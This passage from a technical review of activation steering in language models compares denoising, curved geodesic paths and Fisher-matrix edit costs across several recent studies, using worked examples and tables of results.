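Luo and colleagues first generated activations from pure noise and compared them with real ones using the Fréchet distance, which is lower for more similar distributions. For Llama 1B, the largest GLP scored 0.53, two samples of real activations scored 0.22 against each other, and a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions scored 1.99. For Llama 8B, the scores in the same order were 5.93, 2.60 and 6.91, so GLP's advantage over the autoencoder was much smaller.

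The Fréchet distance compares only means and covariances, so a Gaussian fitted to the activations could also get a low score. A low score therefore cannot show that GLP has learned a curved shape, such as the loop formed by the days of the week. Plots of the two leading directions of variation also looked alike for real and generated activations, but they leave out every other direction.

A more informative test is whether the language model can use GLP's activations. Luo and colleagues took natural activations from Llama 8B, added noise at t = 0.5, removed it with GLP, and returned the results to the model. This raised the model's loss on ordinary text by 0.05, compared with 0.20 for the sparse autoencoder's reconstructions. On the version of Llama trained to follow instructions, the increases were 0.09 for GLP and 0.22 for the autoencoder, even though GLP was trained only on activations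 from the base model. GLP's increases are small, but they come from the correction itself, because the activations had not been steered.

The GLP correction also made steered text more fluent for the same amount of the intended concept. Luo and colleagues found this in tests on 500 sparse-autoencoder features, three personas and positive sentiment, in which they varied the steering strength. The benefit was greatest for very strong edits, where the steering vector was longer than the average activation.

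The GLP examples compare outputs with equal fluency scores. GLP allowed a steering coefficient of 3.0 instead of 2.0 for the evil persona, at a fluency of 34 out of 100, and 1.6 instead of 1.2 for positive sentiment. With ordinary steering, the model continued "as a young child," by repeating that it had been a very good student, while with GLP it wrote about a childhood fascination with a story. A fluency of 34 is still poor, and these tests did not measure whether the model kept other abilities, such as arithmetic.

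Larger GLPs trained on more data did better, and each 60-fold increase in computation halved the gap between the training loss and its estimated minimum. But correcting every token in Llama 8B would take roughly eight times as much computation as running Llama itself, because its GLP has 3.4 billion parameters and runs about 20 times per token.

### The noise level and the intended edit

More noise gives GLP more freedom to correct an activation, but also hides more of the edit. If natural activations were Gaussian and GLP had learned them perfectly, we could calculate how much of an edit survives. Let σ be the natural standard deviation along the edit's direction, after standardisation. The surviving share is

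(1 − t)σ / √((1 − t)²σ² + t²)

| Natural standard deviation | t = 0.2 | t = 0.5 | t = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99% | 89% | 45% |
| 1 | 97% | 71% | 24% |
| 0.1 | 37% | 10% | 2% |

In this simplified setting, denoising brings an activation back towards the manifold mainly by removing movement along directions in which activations vary little. The Mahalanobis distance also penalises movement along these directions most heavily. But if the target behaviour depends on movement along one of them, denoising will remove the intended edit too. This is a concern because the vectors that Cai and colleagues trained to improve reasoning lay mostly outside the directions of greatest variance.

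In the running example, both coordinates have a standard deviation of 1 after standardisation. At t = 0.5, an edit meant to lower the probe's reading by 2 would lower it by only 1.41 on average. To get the full reduction, an editor would have to make the edit about 40% longer before correcting it. Luo and colleagues also used stronger steering with GLP in their matched examples.

Denoising would also replace half the variance in each coordinate with random variation, because neither coordinate helps to predict the other. Real activations have many correlated coordinates, so GLP can recover much more of the original, as the small increases in loss suggest. Luo and colleagues propose also giving GLP the clean activation, which could reduce the loss further. They note that GLP corrects each token's activation separately, so the activations may be plausible individually but not as a sequence.

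### Following a curve instead of a straight line

GLP moves an activation off the manifold and then tries to bring it back. Another approach is to follow the manifold throughout, which requires a cost for whole paths rather than single steps. Wurgaft and colleagues define the length of a path h(t) as

∫ √(ḣᵀM(h)ḣ) dt

where ḣ is the path's direction and speed at time t. As before, M sets the price of movement, but now the price can vary from place to place. The shortest path between two activations under a given M is called a geodesic. They compare three choices:

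| Geometry | M(h) | Cheapest path |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | I | a straight line |
| Density-based | I / (αp(h) + β) | one that stays where natural activations are common |
| Output-based | JᵀJ + εI | one along which the model's output changes least |

Here p(h) is proportional to the density of natural activations, α and β are positive constants, and ε is a small positive number that makes a change in any direction count as at least slightly disruptive. J is the matrix of derivatives of the square roots of the possible answers' probabilities with respect to the activation.

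On the circle of weekdays, the straight line from Monday to Thursday has length 1.95 and the arc has length 2.69. The density-based geometry makes the arc the shorter path if it weights movement off the circle at least 1.38 times as heavily as movement along it. This weighting depends on α and β. Between neighbouring days, the arc is only 3% longer than the straight line.

Each point on the path is a separate edit, and the language model receives only the activation at the point the editor chose. A curved path and a straight path that end at the same natural activation therefore give identical results at the end and differ only for partial edits. The choice of path doesn't matter if the editor replaces the activation outright with a natural one, but it does matter for a safety edit designed to lower a reading by a set amount, because that edit will usually stop partway.

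### Steering between weekdays, months, letters and ages

Wurgaft and colleagues reduce the activations at layer 28 to 64 dimensions, average those with the same correct answer, and draw a smooth curve through the averages in their known order. They use this curve instead of searching for the shortest path under the density-based geometry. To steer from Tuesday to Friday, they replace the activation with points along the curve. The comparison method uses points on the straight line between the same endpoints.

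They did this for weekdays, months, letters and ages, using 50 points on each path and 16 prompts. To measure how natural the outputs were, they fitted a second curve through the model's average unsteered answer distributions and calculated how far the steered outputs were from it. The table also shows how well the distance between two activations predicts the distance between the corresponding outputs, both along the curve and in a straight line.

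| Task | Output's distance from natural: straight | Output's distance from natural: curved | Correlation with output distance: straight | Correlation with output distance: curved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 | 0.71 | 0.999 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 | 0.36 | 0.999 |

On average, following the curve produced outputs 2.8 times closer to natural ones than following the straight line did. Probability moved steadily from each day to the next along the curve, but jumped between non-neighbouring days along the straight line. Near the middle of the line, unrelated tokens sometimes became more likely than any single answer of the correct type.

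The researchers also worked backwards, choosing a path through the natural outputs and searching for activations that would produce it, without requiring those activations to be natural. The resulting paths resembled the curve through natural activations more than a straight line did. The share of variation they had in common with the curve (R²) was between 0.75 and 0.78 for weekdays, months and letters, and 0.47 for ages, compared with 0.23 to 0.42 for straight lines. This is good evidence that the density-based and output-based geometries largely agree on these tasks, though less so for ages.

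Similar behaviour appeared on a two-dimensional grid that the model had learned from its prompt, where an edit could change the horizontal position without changing the vertical one. In a separate model that predicts video frames of a car in a valley, points on the straight line produced blurred or ambiguous images of the car, while following the curve moved the car smoothly uphill.

All these tasks have a known order and an answer that appears in the next token. Refusal may not have such an order, and the model can refuse in many ways over several sentences. Wurgaft and colleagues have not tested refusal or sycophancy, and they say it may not be possible to infer the geometry of such concepts from behaviour in the same way.

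### Unwanted changes on a straight path

A task with random numbers shows more clearly what kind of damage a straight path can do. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B a long list of numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about a hundred numbers, the model's predictions for the next one closely matched the distribution, so the researchers could measure their mean and spread.

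They then tried to move the model from a mean of 300 to a mean of 500 while keeping the standard deviation at 100. Their steering vector was the difference between the average activations for means of 700 and 300. Partway along this vector, the output reached a mean of 500 but became much more spread out. Following a curve through the average activations for intermediate means changed the mean and largely preserved the spread. With a probe that measured only the mean, both edits would have looked successful, even though the straight edit also made the model more uncertain.

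Sarfati and colleagues got similar results when they moved along a probe's direction instead. With a family of probes, each sensitive to a different mean, they could change direction gradually and keep the spread close to 100, but only for means between about 300 and 500.

### When a straight line does as well

Curves help only where natural activations are curved. Xu and colleagues tested this with about 2,000 personas, such as a pediatrician who avoids conflict. They represented each persona by its average activation over 40 questions, minus the activation with no persona. They then linked each persona to its neighbours and looked for the shortest route through these links, counting distances as shorter along directions in which nearby personas varied more.

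For each pair of personas, they divided the length of this route by the straight-line distance. In the quarter of pairs with the highest ratios, the curved path gave better results in all three models. In Llama-3.1-8B, answers at intermediate points were more consistent with one another (0.72 against 0.58) and personality scores moved towards the target more steadily (0.69 against 0.52). In the quarter with the lowest ratios, all the steering methods performed about equally well, and for one model Slerp gave slightly steadier changes than the curved path.

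Xu and colleagues recommend curved paths when the ratio is above 1.2, as it was for about 60% of random pairs. The ratio depends on how much nearby personas vary as well as on curvature. Both seem to matter. In Llama, straight-line distance correctly identified the more similar of two personas 62.1% of the time. Mahalanobis distance raised this to 64.3%, distance along the network of neighbours to 65.8%, and the two combined to 68.2%.

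However, these paths do not guarantee natural activations, because Xu and colleagues add a point from the curve to the model's current activation instead of replacing the activation with it. The sum may not resemble a natural activation, even though the steering vector resembles a natural persona.

*Beyond Steering Vector* (Jin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) gives further evidence that multi-step edits help, though its method does not require activations to stay near natural ones. It trains a network to take a written description of a concept and edit an activation so that the model produces text showing that concept. The network moves the activation in several small steps, computing a new direction at each one. On concepts absent from its training data, it scored 0.837 with one step, 0.970 with two and 1.015 with three, on a scale from 0 to 2 that combines the concept's presence, instruction-following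 and fluency. Ten steps scored 1.020, hardly better than three.

Putting the concept in the prompt scored 0.762, which was lower than even the one-step version. With a larger model, the three-step method scored 1.113 and prompting scored 1.091. Jin and colleagues found that the learned paths were curved. But taking more steps also lets the network do more computation, so the improvement may not come from the curvature. Since the training only rewarded good text, we also cannot infer from the paths whether natural activations are curved in the same way.

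### Disagreement between a learned geometry and behaviour

Drawing a curve through labelled averages requires someone to supply the labels and their order. In *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) try to learn the geometry instead. They train a network to map activations to a new space in which the distance between two activations matches the difference between the outputs they produce. The shortest paths under the learned distance then approximate the shortest paths in the output-based geometry. The training still needs a list of possible answers, such as the seven days of the week, but no labels for individual prompts.

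They checked the approximation for weekdays by calculating the output-based geometry directly. The learned and directly calculated paths differed by an average of 0.2% of the distance between their endpoints, and the learned version took about 30 seconds per path instead of three minutes. They then repeated the four tasks of Wurgaft and colleagues. The table shows how far the outputs were from natural ones along each path, and the probability of the target answer at its end. The straight line and the labelled curve have the same endpoints, so they share one column for that probability.

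| Task | Possible answers | Distance: straight | Distance: labelled curve | Distance: learned | Target at end: straight or labelled | Target at end: learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 7 | 0.101 | 0.101 | 0.009 | 4.9% | 20.2% |
| Months | 12 | 0.112 | 0.115 | 0.046 | 12.8% | 46.7% |
| Letters | 22 | 0.026 | 0.023 | 0.035 | 6.0% | 7.4% |
| Ages | 91 | 0.188 | 0.208 | 0.531 | 13.8% | 78.5% |

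The learned paths gave much more natural outputs for weekdays and months, but less natural outputs for letters and ages. Oozeer and colleagues attribute this to the learned geometry matching the model's behaviour less closely as the number of possible answers increases. They did not calculate the output-based geometry for the larger tasks, so the fault could lie in the approximation. They trained each network only once, on about a thousand prompts per task, and the weekday prompts covered just 49 distinct questions.

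The other methods' apparent naturalness can also be misleading. On ages, the straight line and the labelled curve gave the target answer a probability of only 13.8%. An edit that barely changes the output will keep it close to normal, so a fair comparison of naturalness would use equally effective edits.

The labelled curve did no better than the straight line in these experiments, whereas Wurgaft and colleagues found it 2.8 times closer to natural outputs. This weakens the case for curved paths, but the reason for the difference is unclear. Oozeer and colleagues used the instruction-tuned version of the model, and the labelled curve often failed to make the target the most likely answer even at its end. It succeeded for only 29% of weekday pairs, compared with 76% for the learned paths.

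Much of the learned method's advantage may come from editing more dimensions. It replaces all 4,096 dimensions of the activation, while the straight line and the labelled curve change only 64. Oozeer and colleagues trained 22 other versions of their network within the same 64 dimensions, and none steered the model better than the straight line. They have not yet tested a straight line in all 4,096 dimensions, which would show how much of the improvement is due to the learned geometry.

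## The smallest change in the model's output

An edit to an activation can do harm only through the model's later output. Length, natural variance and nearness to natural activations measure that harm only indirectly. Measuring how much the edit changes the model's predictions is more direct. By this measure, an edit counts as small if every possible next token keeps nearly the same probability, however far the activation has moved.

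There is also a mathematical argument for measuring an edit by its effect on the model's predictions. Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, points out that a network can store the same information in different coordinates and still compute exactly the same function. The length of an edit and its Σ cost depend on the coordinates, but its effect on predictions stays the same. Its Mahalanobis norm also stays the same, so the argument gives no reason to prefer a cost based on predictions over that norm.

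### From the activation to the next token

The usual measure of a change in predictions is the KL divergence. If a token y has probability p(y) before the edit and p′(y) after it, the KL divergence is the sum over all tokens of

p(y) log(p(y)/p′(y))

It is zero if nothing changes, and its unit is the nat if we use natural logarithms. To use it as a measure of how disruptive an edit is, we need to express it in terms of δ.

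Let z be the vector that leaves the last layer. The model has a fixed vector w for each token, and the inner product wᵀz is that token's score, or logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their total. If A(z) is the logarithm of that total, then log p(y) = wᵀz − A(z), and a change of Δz in the final vector gives

KL = A(z + Δz) − A(z) − w̄ᵀΔz

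where w̄ is the average token vector, weighted by the current probabilities. The gradient of A is w̄, so the first-order terms cancel. What remains, for a small change, is half the second-order term:

KL ≈ ½ΔzᵀHΔz

Here H is the covariance of the token vectors under the current prediction. The edit happens at an earlier layer, so we also need the Jacobian J, whose entries give the rate at which each entry of the final vector changes with each entry of the edited activation. For a small edit Δz ≈ Jδ, and therefore

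KL ≈ ½δᵀGδ, with G = JᵀHJ

J describes how the later layers pass the edit on, and H describes how sensitive the prediction is to the change they produce. G is called the Fisher matrix. For edits at the last layer, Entesari and colleagues interpret the formula as half the variance of the changes in the logits, with each token weighted by its probability. Raising every logit equally doesn't change the output, because softmax ignores it. If a model is split evenly between "yes" and "no", raising the logit of "yes" by 0.2 changes the output by 0.005 nats. If the model gives one answer a probability of 99%, the same edit changes the output by 0.0002 nats.

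Picozzi compared the formula with the actual KL divergence in 99 measurements on 11 models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. For small edits, the median ratio of measured to predicted KL was 1.000, and all the ratios were between 0.948 and 1.224.

Real Fisher matrices are very uneven. *FishBack* reports that in GPT-2 Small, whose activations have 768 dimensions, the effective number of directions that matter to the prediction ranged from 18 to 131, depending on the layer. In Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, with 4,096 dimensions, it was only about three to six. This may explain why ordinary steering vectors often work fairly well. An edit can point far from the best direction and still disrupt the output only slightly, provided the error lies in directions that barely affect the next-token prediction.

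### Four edits under two Fisher matrices

Σ describes which activations a model produces, while G depends on what the later layers do with them. We can therefore imagine two models with the same activations and the same probe as in the running example, but different later layers. If G = diag(1, 4), predictions are more sensitive to the second coordinate. The vector G⁻¹q is (1, 0.25), and scaling it to lower the reading by 2 gives

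δ = (−1.6, −0.4)

If G = diag(4, 1), predictions are more sensitive to the first coordinate, and the edit is

δ = (−0.4, −1.6)

The table gives the approximate KL divergence that each edit causes in each model.

| Edit | Minimises | KL if G = diag(1, 4) | KL if G = diag(4, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −1) | length | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| (−0.2, −1.8) | Σ cost | 6.5 | 1.7 |
| (−1.8, −0.2) | Mahalanobis norm | 1.7 | 6.5 |
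| (−1.6, −0.4) | KL for diag(1, 4) | 1.6 | 5.2 |
| (−0.4, −1.6) | KL for diag(4, 1) | 5.2 | 1.6 |

These divergences are too large for the approximation to be reliable, but dividing G by 100 would divide all of them by 100 and leave the edits unchanged.

In the model with G = diag(1, 4), the Mahalanobis edit changes the output 6% more than the best edit does, and the Σ edit changes it four times as much as the best edit. In the other model, these two figures are swapped. The shortest edit changes the output 56% more than the best edit in both models. Because both models produce the same activations, an experimenter could not determine from activation data alone whether the Mahalanobis edit or the Σ edit is less disruptive.

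*FishBack* derives a general formula for the penalty of using the wrong matrix. When both matrices are diagonal, we divide each entry of G by the matching entry of M and call the results b. The wrong matrix then multiplies the lowest possible KL by

1 + variance(b) / mean(b)²

where each coordinate's weight is its share of qᵀG⁻¹q. For the Mahalanobis edit with G = diag(1, 4), the values of b are 9 and 4 and their weights are 0.8 and 0.2. The mean is 8 and the variance is 4, so the factor is 1 + 4/64, or about 1.06. A matrix that misprices every direction by the same factor does no harm. The penalty comes from uneven mispricing in the directions that affect the reading.

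Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, made a related comparison in three real models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They steered along directions ranging from a good linear probe to the difference of averages, adjusted the strength so that each caused the same average KL on 200 neutral sentences, and measured how much each changed the behaviour. In theory, multiplying the best probe's direction by the covariance gives the difference of averages, so for that probe, the shortest edit follows the probe and the Mahalanobis edit follows the difference of averages.

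For truthfulness, the probe's direction had only 21% to 64% of the effect of the difference of averages at the same KL. We would expect this if the models resembled the one with G = diag(1, 4), where the Mahalanobis edit does better than the shortest one. For sentiment, the two directions were about equally effective, and a direction between them did 27% to 56% better than the difference of averages. That gain shrank or disappeared when the texts used to find the directions matched the texts being steered. The reasoning vectors trained by Cai and colleagues, by contrast, mostly avoided high-variance directions, which keeps the Σ cost low. These results from real models therefore do not support using one activation statistic for every behaviour.

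### Wanted and unwanted changes

KL divergence includes every change in the model's prediction, even the one the editor wants. For example, if a model is about to comply with a dangerous request, making it refuse requires a large change. The success condition excludes edits that do too little to prevent compliance, which could otherwise have the lowest KL. The remaining question is whether, among the edits that meet this condition, the one with the lowest total KL also has the fewest side effects.

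*The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the prompt "He is my" and an edit that should make the next word female. The edit should move probability from "father" to "mother" without changing the probability of "friend". Suppose the probabilities are 40% for "father", 10% for "mother", 20% for "brother", 5% for "sister" and 25% for "friend". An ideal edit that makes male and female words equally likely gives "father" and "mother" 25% each, gives "brother" and "sister" 12.5% each, and leaves "friend" at 25%.

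The male word is four times as likely as the female one in both pairs before the edit, and equally likely in both after it. When the odds are the same in every pair in this way, the concept is separable, and the total splits into two parts:

total KL = (share of probability on paired words) × (KL of the male–female split) + (KL of everything else)

In the example, the wanted change contributes 0.75 × 0.193, or about 0.145 nats, to the total KL, and nothing else changes. This amount is the same for every edit that reaches the same split, so the edit with the lowest total KL also has the lowest unwanted KL. If "brother" and "sister" had started out equally likely while "father" was still four times as likely as "mother", the total KL would not divide this way, and the guarantee would not hold. *FishBack* also gives a case where a concept is separable at the starting point but not after any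 step, however small.

Park and colleagues edit the final vector z, where they can find the edit with the lowest KL without assuming it is small. Ordinary steering adds the probe's direction to z. Their method, dual steering, instead chooses the new z so that the average token vector w̄ moves along the probe's direction. For a small step, w̄ changes by HΔz, so dual steering gives the usual solution with M = H. They tried to change verbs to the third person in Gemma-3-4B, after a prompt ending in "what it costs US taxpayers to build and". Partway through the change, ordinary steering gave a lot of probability to the unrelated word "to". Dual steering moved probability directly from "maintain" and "operate" to "maintains" and "operates".

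A refusal is harder to treat this way. The words "Sure" and "Sorry" might form a pair at the start of an answer, but the many ways to continue a refusal don't pair naturally with the many ways to continue a set of instructions. Separability is therefore a reasonable assumption for some grammatical changes but doubtful for most safety edits.

KL also doesn't measure the meaning of a change. Moving probability from "big" to "large" can produce the same KL as moving it from a correct answer to a wrong one. Sadeghi and Becker similarly warn that, in their own comparison, equal KL on neutral text does not guarantee equal disruption of a particular task.

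### Changing verb forms with the Fisher matrix

Most steering happens well before the last layer, and *FishBack* extends the method to those layers by using G instead of H. The probe still measures the concept in the final vector. If β is the probe's direction in that vector, the corresponding direction at the edited layer is q = Jᵀβ. The edit therefore cannot succeed by changing only what the later layers ignore.

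The Jacobian is essential when H is used at an earlier layer. Without it, H did no better than assuming a flat geometry in the two 8-billion-parameter models, and did worse at three of the four layers tested in GPT-2 Small.

The experiments tested three changes of verb form, from "run" to "runs", "running" or "ran". The prompts were passages of web text ending where the model's three most likely next tokens were all relevant verb forms. Each method had to raise the new form's share of the verb probability to 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. The side effect was the off-target KL, which measures the change in the relative probabilities of all other tokens. The table shows the median ratio of each method's off-target KL to the Fisher method's.

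| Compared with | GPT-2 Small | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAA (difference of averages) | 1.42 | 2.22 | 1.77 |
| ActAdd (one pair of prompts) | 6.52 | 3.50 | 2.93 |
| ITI (probe directions) | 2.01 | 3.08 | 3.61 |
| ReFT (trained edit) | 2.67 | 2.20 | 1.93 |
| Representation Surgery (affine map) | 1.97 | 2.75 | 2.11 |
| The same method with M = I | 1.30 | 1.79 | 2.45 |
| Best of the five baselines in each case | 1.25 | 1.64 | 1.49 |

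The row with M = I is the best test of the Fisher matrix itself, because that version also recalculates q for each prompt and step but moves straight along q. On GPT-2 Small, it had 30% more off-target KL at the median than the Fisher method, which did better in 80% of cases. Much of the Fisher method's larger advantage over methods such as ActAdd therefore probably comes from adapting the direction to each prompt, which does not require G.

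The figures for the larger models cover only early and middle layers. About three-quarters of the way through those models, the advantage over the M = I version was no longer significant. The comparisons also include only cases where both methods reached the target. On Qwen3-8B, the M = I version reached 23% to 36% of targets and the Fisher method reached 68% to 75%, so the ratio of 2.45 comes from a minority of cases.

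The tested method differs from the theory's optimal edit because it fixes how much of each step lies along q, to make steady progress, and takes only the sideways part from the Fisher solution. In the larger models, the Fisher solution had a median cosine of 0.68 to 0.87 with q, while the step used had a cosine of 0.5. The experiments therefore support a correction based on G but don't test the exact formula.

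Off-target KL, the measure of side effects, also leaves out how probability is divided among verbs, so an edit could turn "maintain" into "operates" without affecting the score. *FishBack* argues that the measure captures most of the unwanted change because the verb forms have only a small share of the probability. But the experiment accepted a prompt only if its three most likely tokens were verb forms with at least 70% of the probability between them. The theorem about separable concepts covers changes among verbs, but the reported results do not.

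Calculating G in full is impractical for a large model. The researchers approximate it with 50 directions, which takes about as much computation as 280 partial runs of the model per prompt, whereas an editor can compute Σ once and reuse it. They also add a multiple of the identity to G, and Picozzi found that this kind of addition can change the edit substantially if the network stores its activations in different coordinates. In practice, the method therefore loses some of the independence from coordinates that was an argument for using predictions.

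### Choosing the prompts to protect

The Fisher matrix is computed for one activation on one prompt, while a steering vector often applies to every prompt. Suppose that in the running example a dangerous request has G = diag(4, 1) and an arithmetic problem has G = diag(1, 4). The edit with the lowest KL on the dangerous request is (−0.4, −1.6), which causes a KL of 5.2 on the arithmetic problem. But the editor wants the answer to the dangerous request to change. The right matrix for protecting arithmetic is the arithmetic problem's G, which gives the edit (−1.6, −0.4) and reduces the KL there to 1.6. If both prompts matter equally, the average of the two matrices is diag(2.5, 2.5), and the best edit is the shortest one.

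This suggests measuring the effect on the behaviour with one set of prompts and the disruption with another. Picozzi did so in four models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, aiming to make them prefer true statements or be less sycophantic. He computed each edit from four prompts that showed the behaviour, and measured disruption using the average Fisher matrix of four reference prompts. The edits had the intended average effect on eight new prompts in all 24 combinations of model, aim and strength. At equal strength, they changed the text that followed the reference prompts about three to six times less, as measured by KL, than Euclidean edits did, and at least two times less than edits that took G from the prompts showing the behaviour.

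However, the reference text came from the same four prompts that supplied the Fisher matrix. The experiment shows that an editor can protect chosen prompts, but not that the protection extends to others. A safety edit would need a much broader set of prompts, covering arithmetic, factual questions and anything else users rely on.

*Steering Without Side Effects* (2024) applies the same principle to the model's weights. It trains the model so that steering causes little KL divergence on general questions. Steering remained effective on jailbreak prompts, which differ from the general questions used in training, although this training could have weakened the wanted effect too.

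### When the edit is too large for the formula

The formula ½δᵀGδ can badly underestimate the change in output that a safety edit needs. Suppose a model gives "Sure" a probability of 99% and "Sorry" 1%, and an edit raises the logit of "Sorry" by 6, which raises its probability to about 80%. The formula predicts a KL of 0.18 nats, but the true value is 1.55. The estimate is too low because G is calculated from the original probabilities, where "Sorry" is so unlikely that a small change to its logit barely affects the output. The same change has a larger effect once "Sorry" becomes likely.

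The layers between the edit and the output can cause the same problem. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) reports that moving from one prompt's activation to another's after the first layer hardly changed the output for much of the way, then changed it sharply at a boundary. Inside a stable region, G is small in most directions and doesn't indicate how near the boundary is. Part of this pattern may come from the measure itself, since *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) reports a similar step in KL even when the change is at the last layer, with no later layers to produce it.

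The usual remedy is to take many small steps and recompute G along the way. Picozzi found that such paths accumulated 11 to 127 times less KL than Euclidean paths with the same effect on the behaviour. These totals are the sum of the KL at each step, not the KL between the original and final predictions. For single steps, the actual advantage over Euclidean edits was 92% of the predicted advantage at the smallest of three step sizes and 76% at the largest.

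The Fisher direction may be more reliable than the predicted KL. *FishBack* tested it in a small artificial softmax model where the true minimum could be found. The Fisher direction had a median cosine of at least 0.997 with the best direction, even though the steps were typically hundreds of times longer than the range in which the theory guarantees an accurate KL. But an artificial model may not have the sharp boundaries found in real ones.

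### From the next token to the whole answer

Small changes at each token can add up to a large change in the answer. In *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression*, Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2025) used a steering vector to shorten models' reasoning. They chose its strength to keep the KL at each token below 0.001 nats, yet the reasoning became up to 67% shorter with no loss of accuracy. At that limit, the KL over 1,000 tokens could add up to 1 nat, which is enough for a noticeably different text. Some tokens may exceed the limit, because the choice of strength relies on typical sensitivities estimated from 50 examples.

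An edit may change the output most in the first few tokens. *Steering Externalities* (2026) reports that KL divergence peaked there and then settled, and that this early shift could determine the course of the whole answer.

Entesari and colleagues therefore start from the KL of the whole answer. They look for edits that maximise

E[R] − λ × KL(whole answer)

where R is a score for the answer and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The KL of the whole answer is the sum of the expected KLs at each token, given what the edited model has already written. This makes it hard to optimise, because an edit at one token also changes the text that comes before every later token.

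They replace it with a penalty that is easier to calculate:

½(δ₁ᵀG₁δ₁ + δ₂ᵀG₂δ₂ + …)

Here δ₁ is the edit at the first token, and G₁ is the average Fisher matrix at that position over answers from the unedited model. Each edit changes the final vector, so there are no later layers and J is the identity. The penalty leaves out the effect of each edit on later text, and it relies on the edited model writing much the same text as the original.

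They prove a limit on the resulting error. If B is the most that the output matrix can stretch a vector and V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, the error in the gradient for token t is at most

3B³‖δₜ‖² + √V B³‖δₜ‖ × (total length of earlier edits) + B³ × (total squared length of later edits)

Halving every edit divides this limit by four but only halves the gradient, so the approximation becomes accurate for small enough edits. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, √V is 316, and an answer can have hundreds of edited tokens, so the limit is almost certainly too loose to guarantee anything about edits of the size used in the experiments.

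Those experiments used four models with 1.2 billion to 14 billion parameters. All four answered questions from a preference dataset, and a reward model scored their answers. Three also wrote short programs. For each prompt, the method, MISVO, generated at least several hundred answers while adjusting the edits, and kept the best one. The experiments compared MISVO with choosing the best of equally many unedited answers and with AISP, another method that searches for edits at the same place. MISVO had the highest average score in five of the seven combinations of model and task, tied with unedited sampling in one, and lost to AISP in one.

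Entesari and colleagues also measured how much the smallest model's predictions changed, using text the unedited model generated for 100 prompts. Length here means the combined length of all the edits in an answer.

| Method | Score | Length | KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher penalty (MISVO) | 9.60 | 340 | 47.5 |
| No penalty | 9.31 | 475 | 162.2 |
| AISP | 9.28 | 2,632 | 303.9 |
| Best of 256 unedited answers | 8.89 | – | – |
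| Direct KL penalty | 8.49 | 459 | 120.1 |
| Length penalty | 8.39 | 48 | 0.92 |

The Fisher penalty gave a higher score than no penalty, with less than a third of the KL. Penalising the KL directly gave a lower score and a higher KL than the Fisher penalty, perhaps because estimates of the KL's gradient are noisy. The length penalty gave by far the lowest KL, but it scored lower than unedited sampling.

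This does not show that length is the wrong thing to penalize. A length penalty can be much stricter than a Fisher penalty with the same weight, because the Fisher penalty barely penalizes edits in most directions. A weaker length penalty would have allowed larger edits, with a higher KL and possibly a higher score. A fair test would vary each penalty's weight and compare scores at equal KL. Entesari and colleagues did not do this.

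## Unnatural activations that do no harm, and edits that work by the wrong mechanism

KL divergence does not depend on how the later layers compute a prediction. Two edits can produce the same answer, one through the computation the model normally uses for that answer and the other through neurons that are inactive on ordinary text. An edited activation can also be unlike any the model produces naturally and still leave the output unchanged.

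*Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) studies both cases in interpretability research, where experimenters edit activations to learn how a model works. If changing a supposed "plural" direction makes a model write "are" instead of "is", the experimenter may conclude that the model uses this direction to choose verb forms. That conclusion could be wrong if the edit worked in a way that never occurs on natural text.

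### Mixing two natural activations

A common experiment replaces some coordinates of an activation with the values they have on another prompt. Suppose natural activations fill a disc of radius r around the origin, so that (r, 0) and (0, r) both lie on its edge. Replacing the second coordinate of (r, 0) with that of (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the disc, about 1.41r from the centre.

If we draw both points at random from the disc, about 9.5% of their mixtures fall outside it. On a thin ring, such as the loop of weekday activations, almost every mixture falls off the ring. Grant and colleagues prove that the only convex regions that contain all their own mixtures are boxes with sides parallel to the axes. In any other convex region, the values one coordinate can take depend on the others, so combining coordinates from different points can produce a point outside the region.

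The proof does not cover adding a steering vector, so three kinds of edit were also measured in language models. The first added a difference between average activations, and the second replaced activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions. The third used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that copying the value along it from one prompt to another changes the answer as intended. In all three cases, the edited activations were farther from natural ones than two sets of natural activations were from each other. Such edits still often change the answer as intended, so an edit can work even when it moves activations outside the natural distribution.

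### Changes with no effect on later layers

Let ψ be everything the model computes after the edited layer, and let X be a set of activations. The behavioural null-space contains every edit δ for which

ψ(h + δ) = ψ(h) for all h in X

Grant and colleagues call a departure from natural activations harmless for most purposes when the output stays the same however large the edit is. A Fisher cost of zero guarantees this only for small edits.

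An edit can do no harm and still be useless. Suppose the later layers in the running example use only the second coordinate. The edit (−2, 0) then lowers the probe's reading by the required 2 but doesn't change the model's behaviour. An edit that changes behaviour must have some component outside the null-space.

The size of the null-space depends on where the edit happens. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) points out that each MLP layer of GPT-2 Small, which processes one token position at a time, has 3,072 hidden neurons but only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of hidden activity have no effect. In the residual stream after layer 8, where most steering methods would make their edits, the paper found no direction that leaves every later component unaffected. The uneven Fisher matrices of larger models suggest that many directions there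 have a small but nonzero effect.

Harmless changes can also lie outside the null-space. Suppose later layers depend only on whether one coordinate is positive, and this coordinate is naturally large whenever a second one is. Lowering the first from 5 to 1 while the second stays large creates a combination that never occurs naturally, but the output stays the same. Lowering it to −1 would change the output, so this direction is not in the null-space.

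### A steering vector that switches on a silent unit

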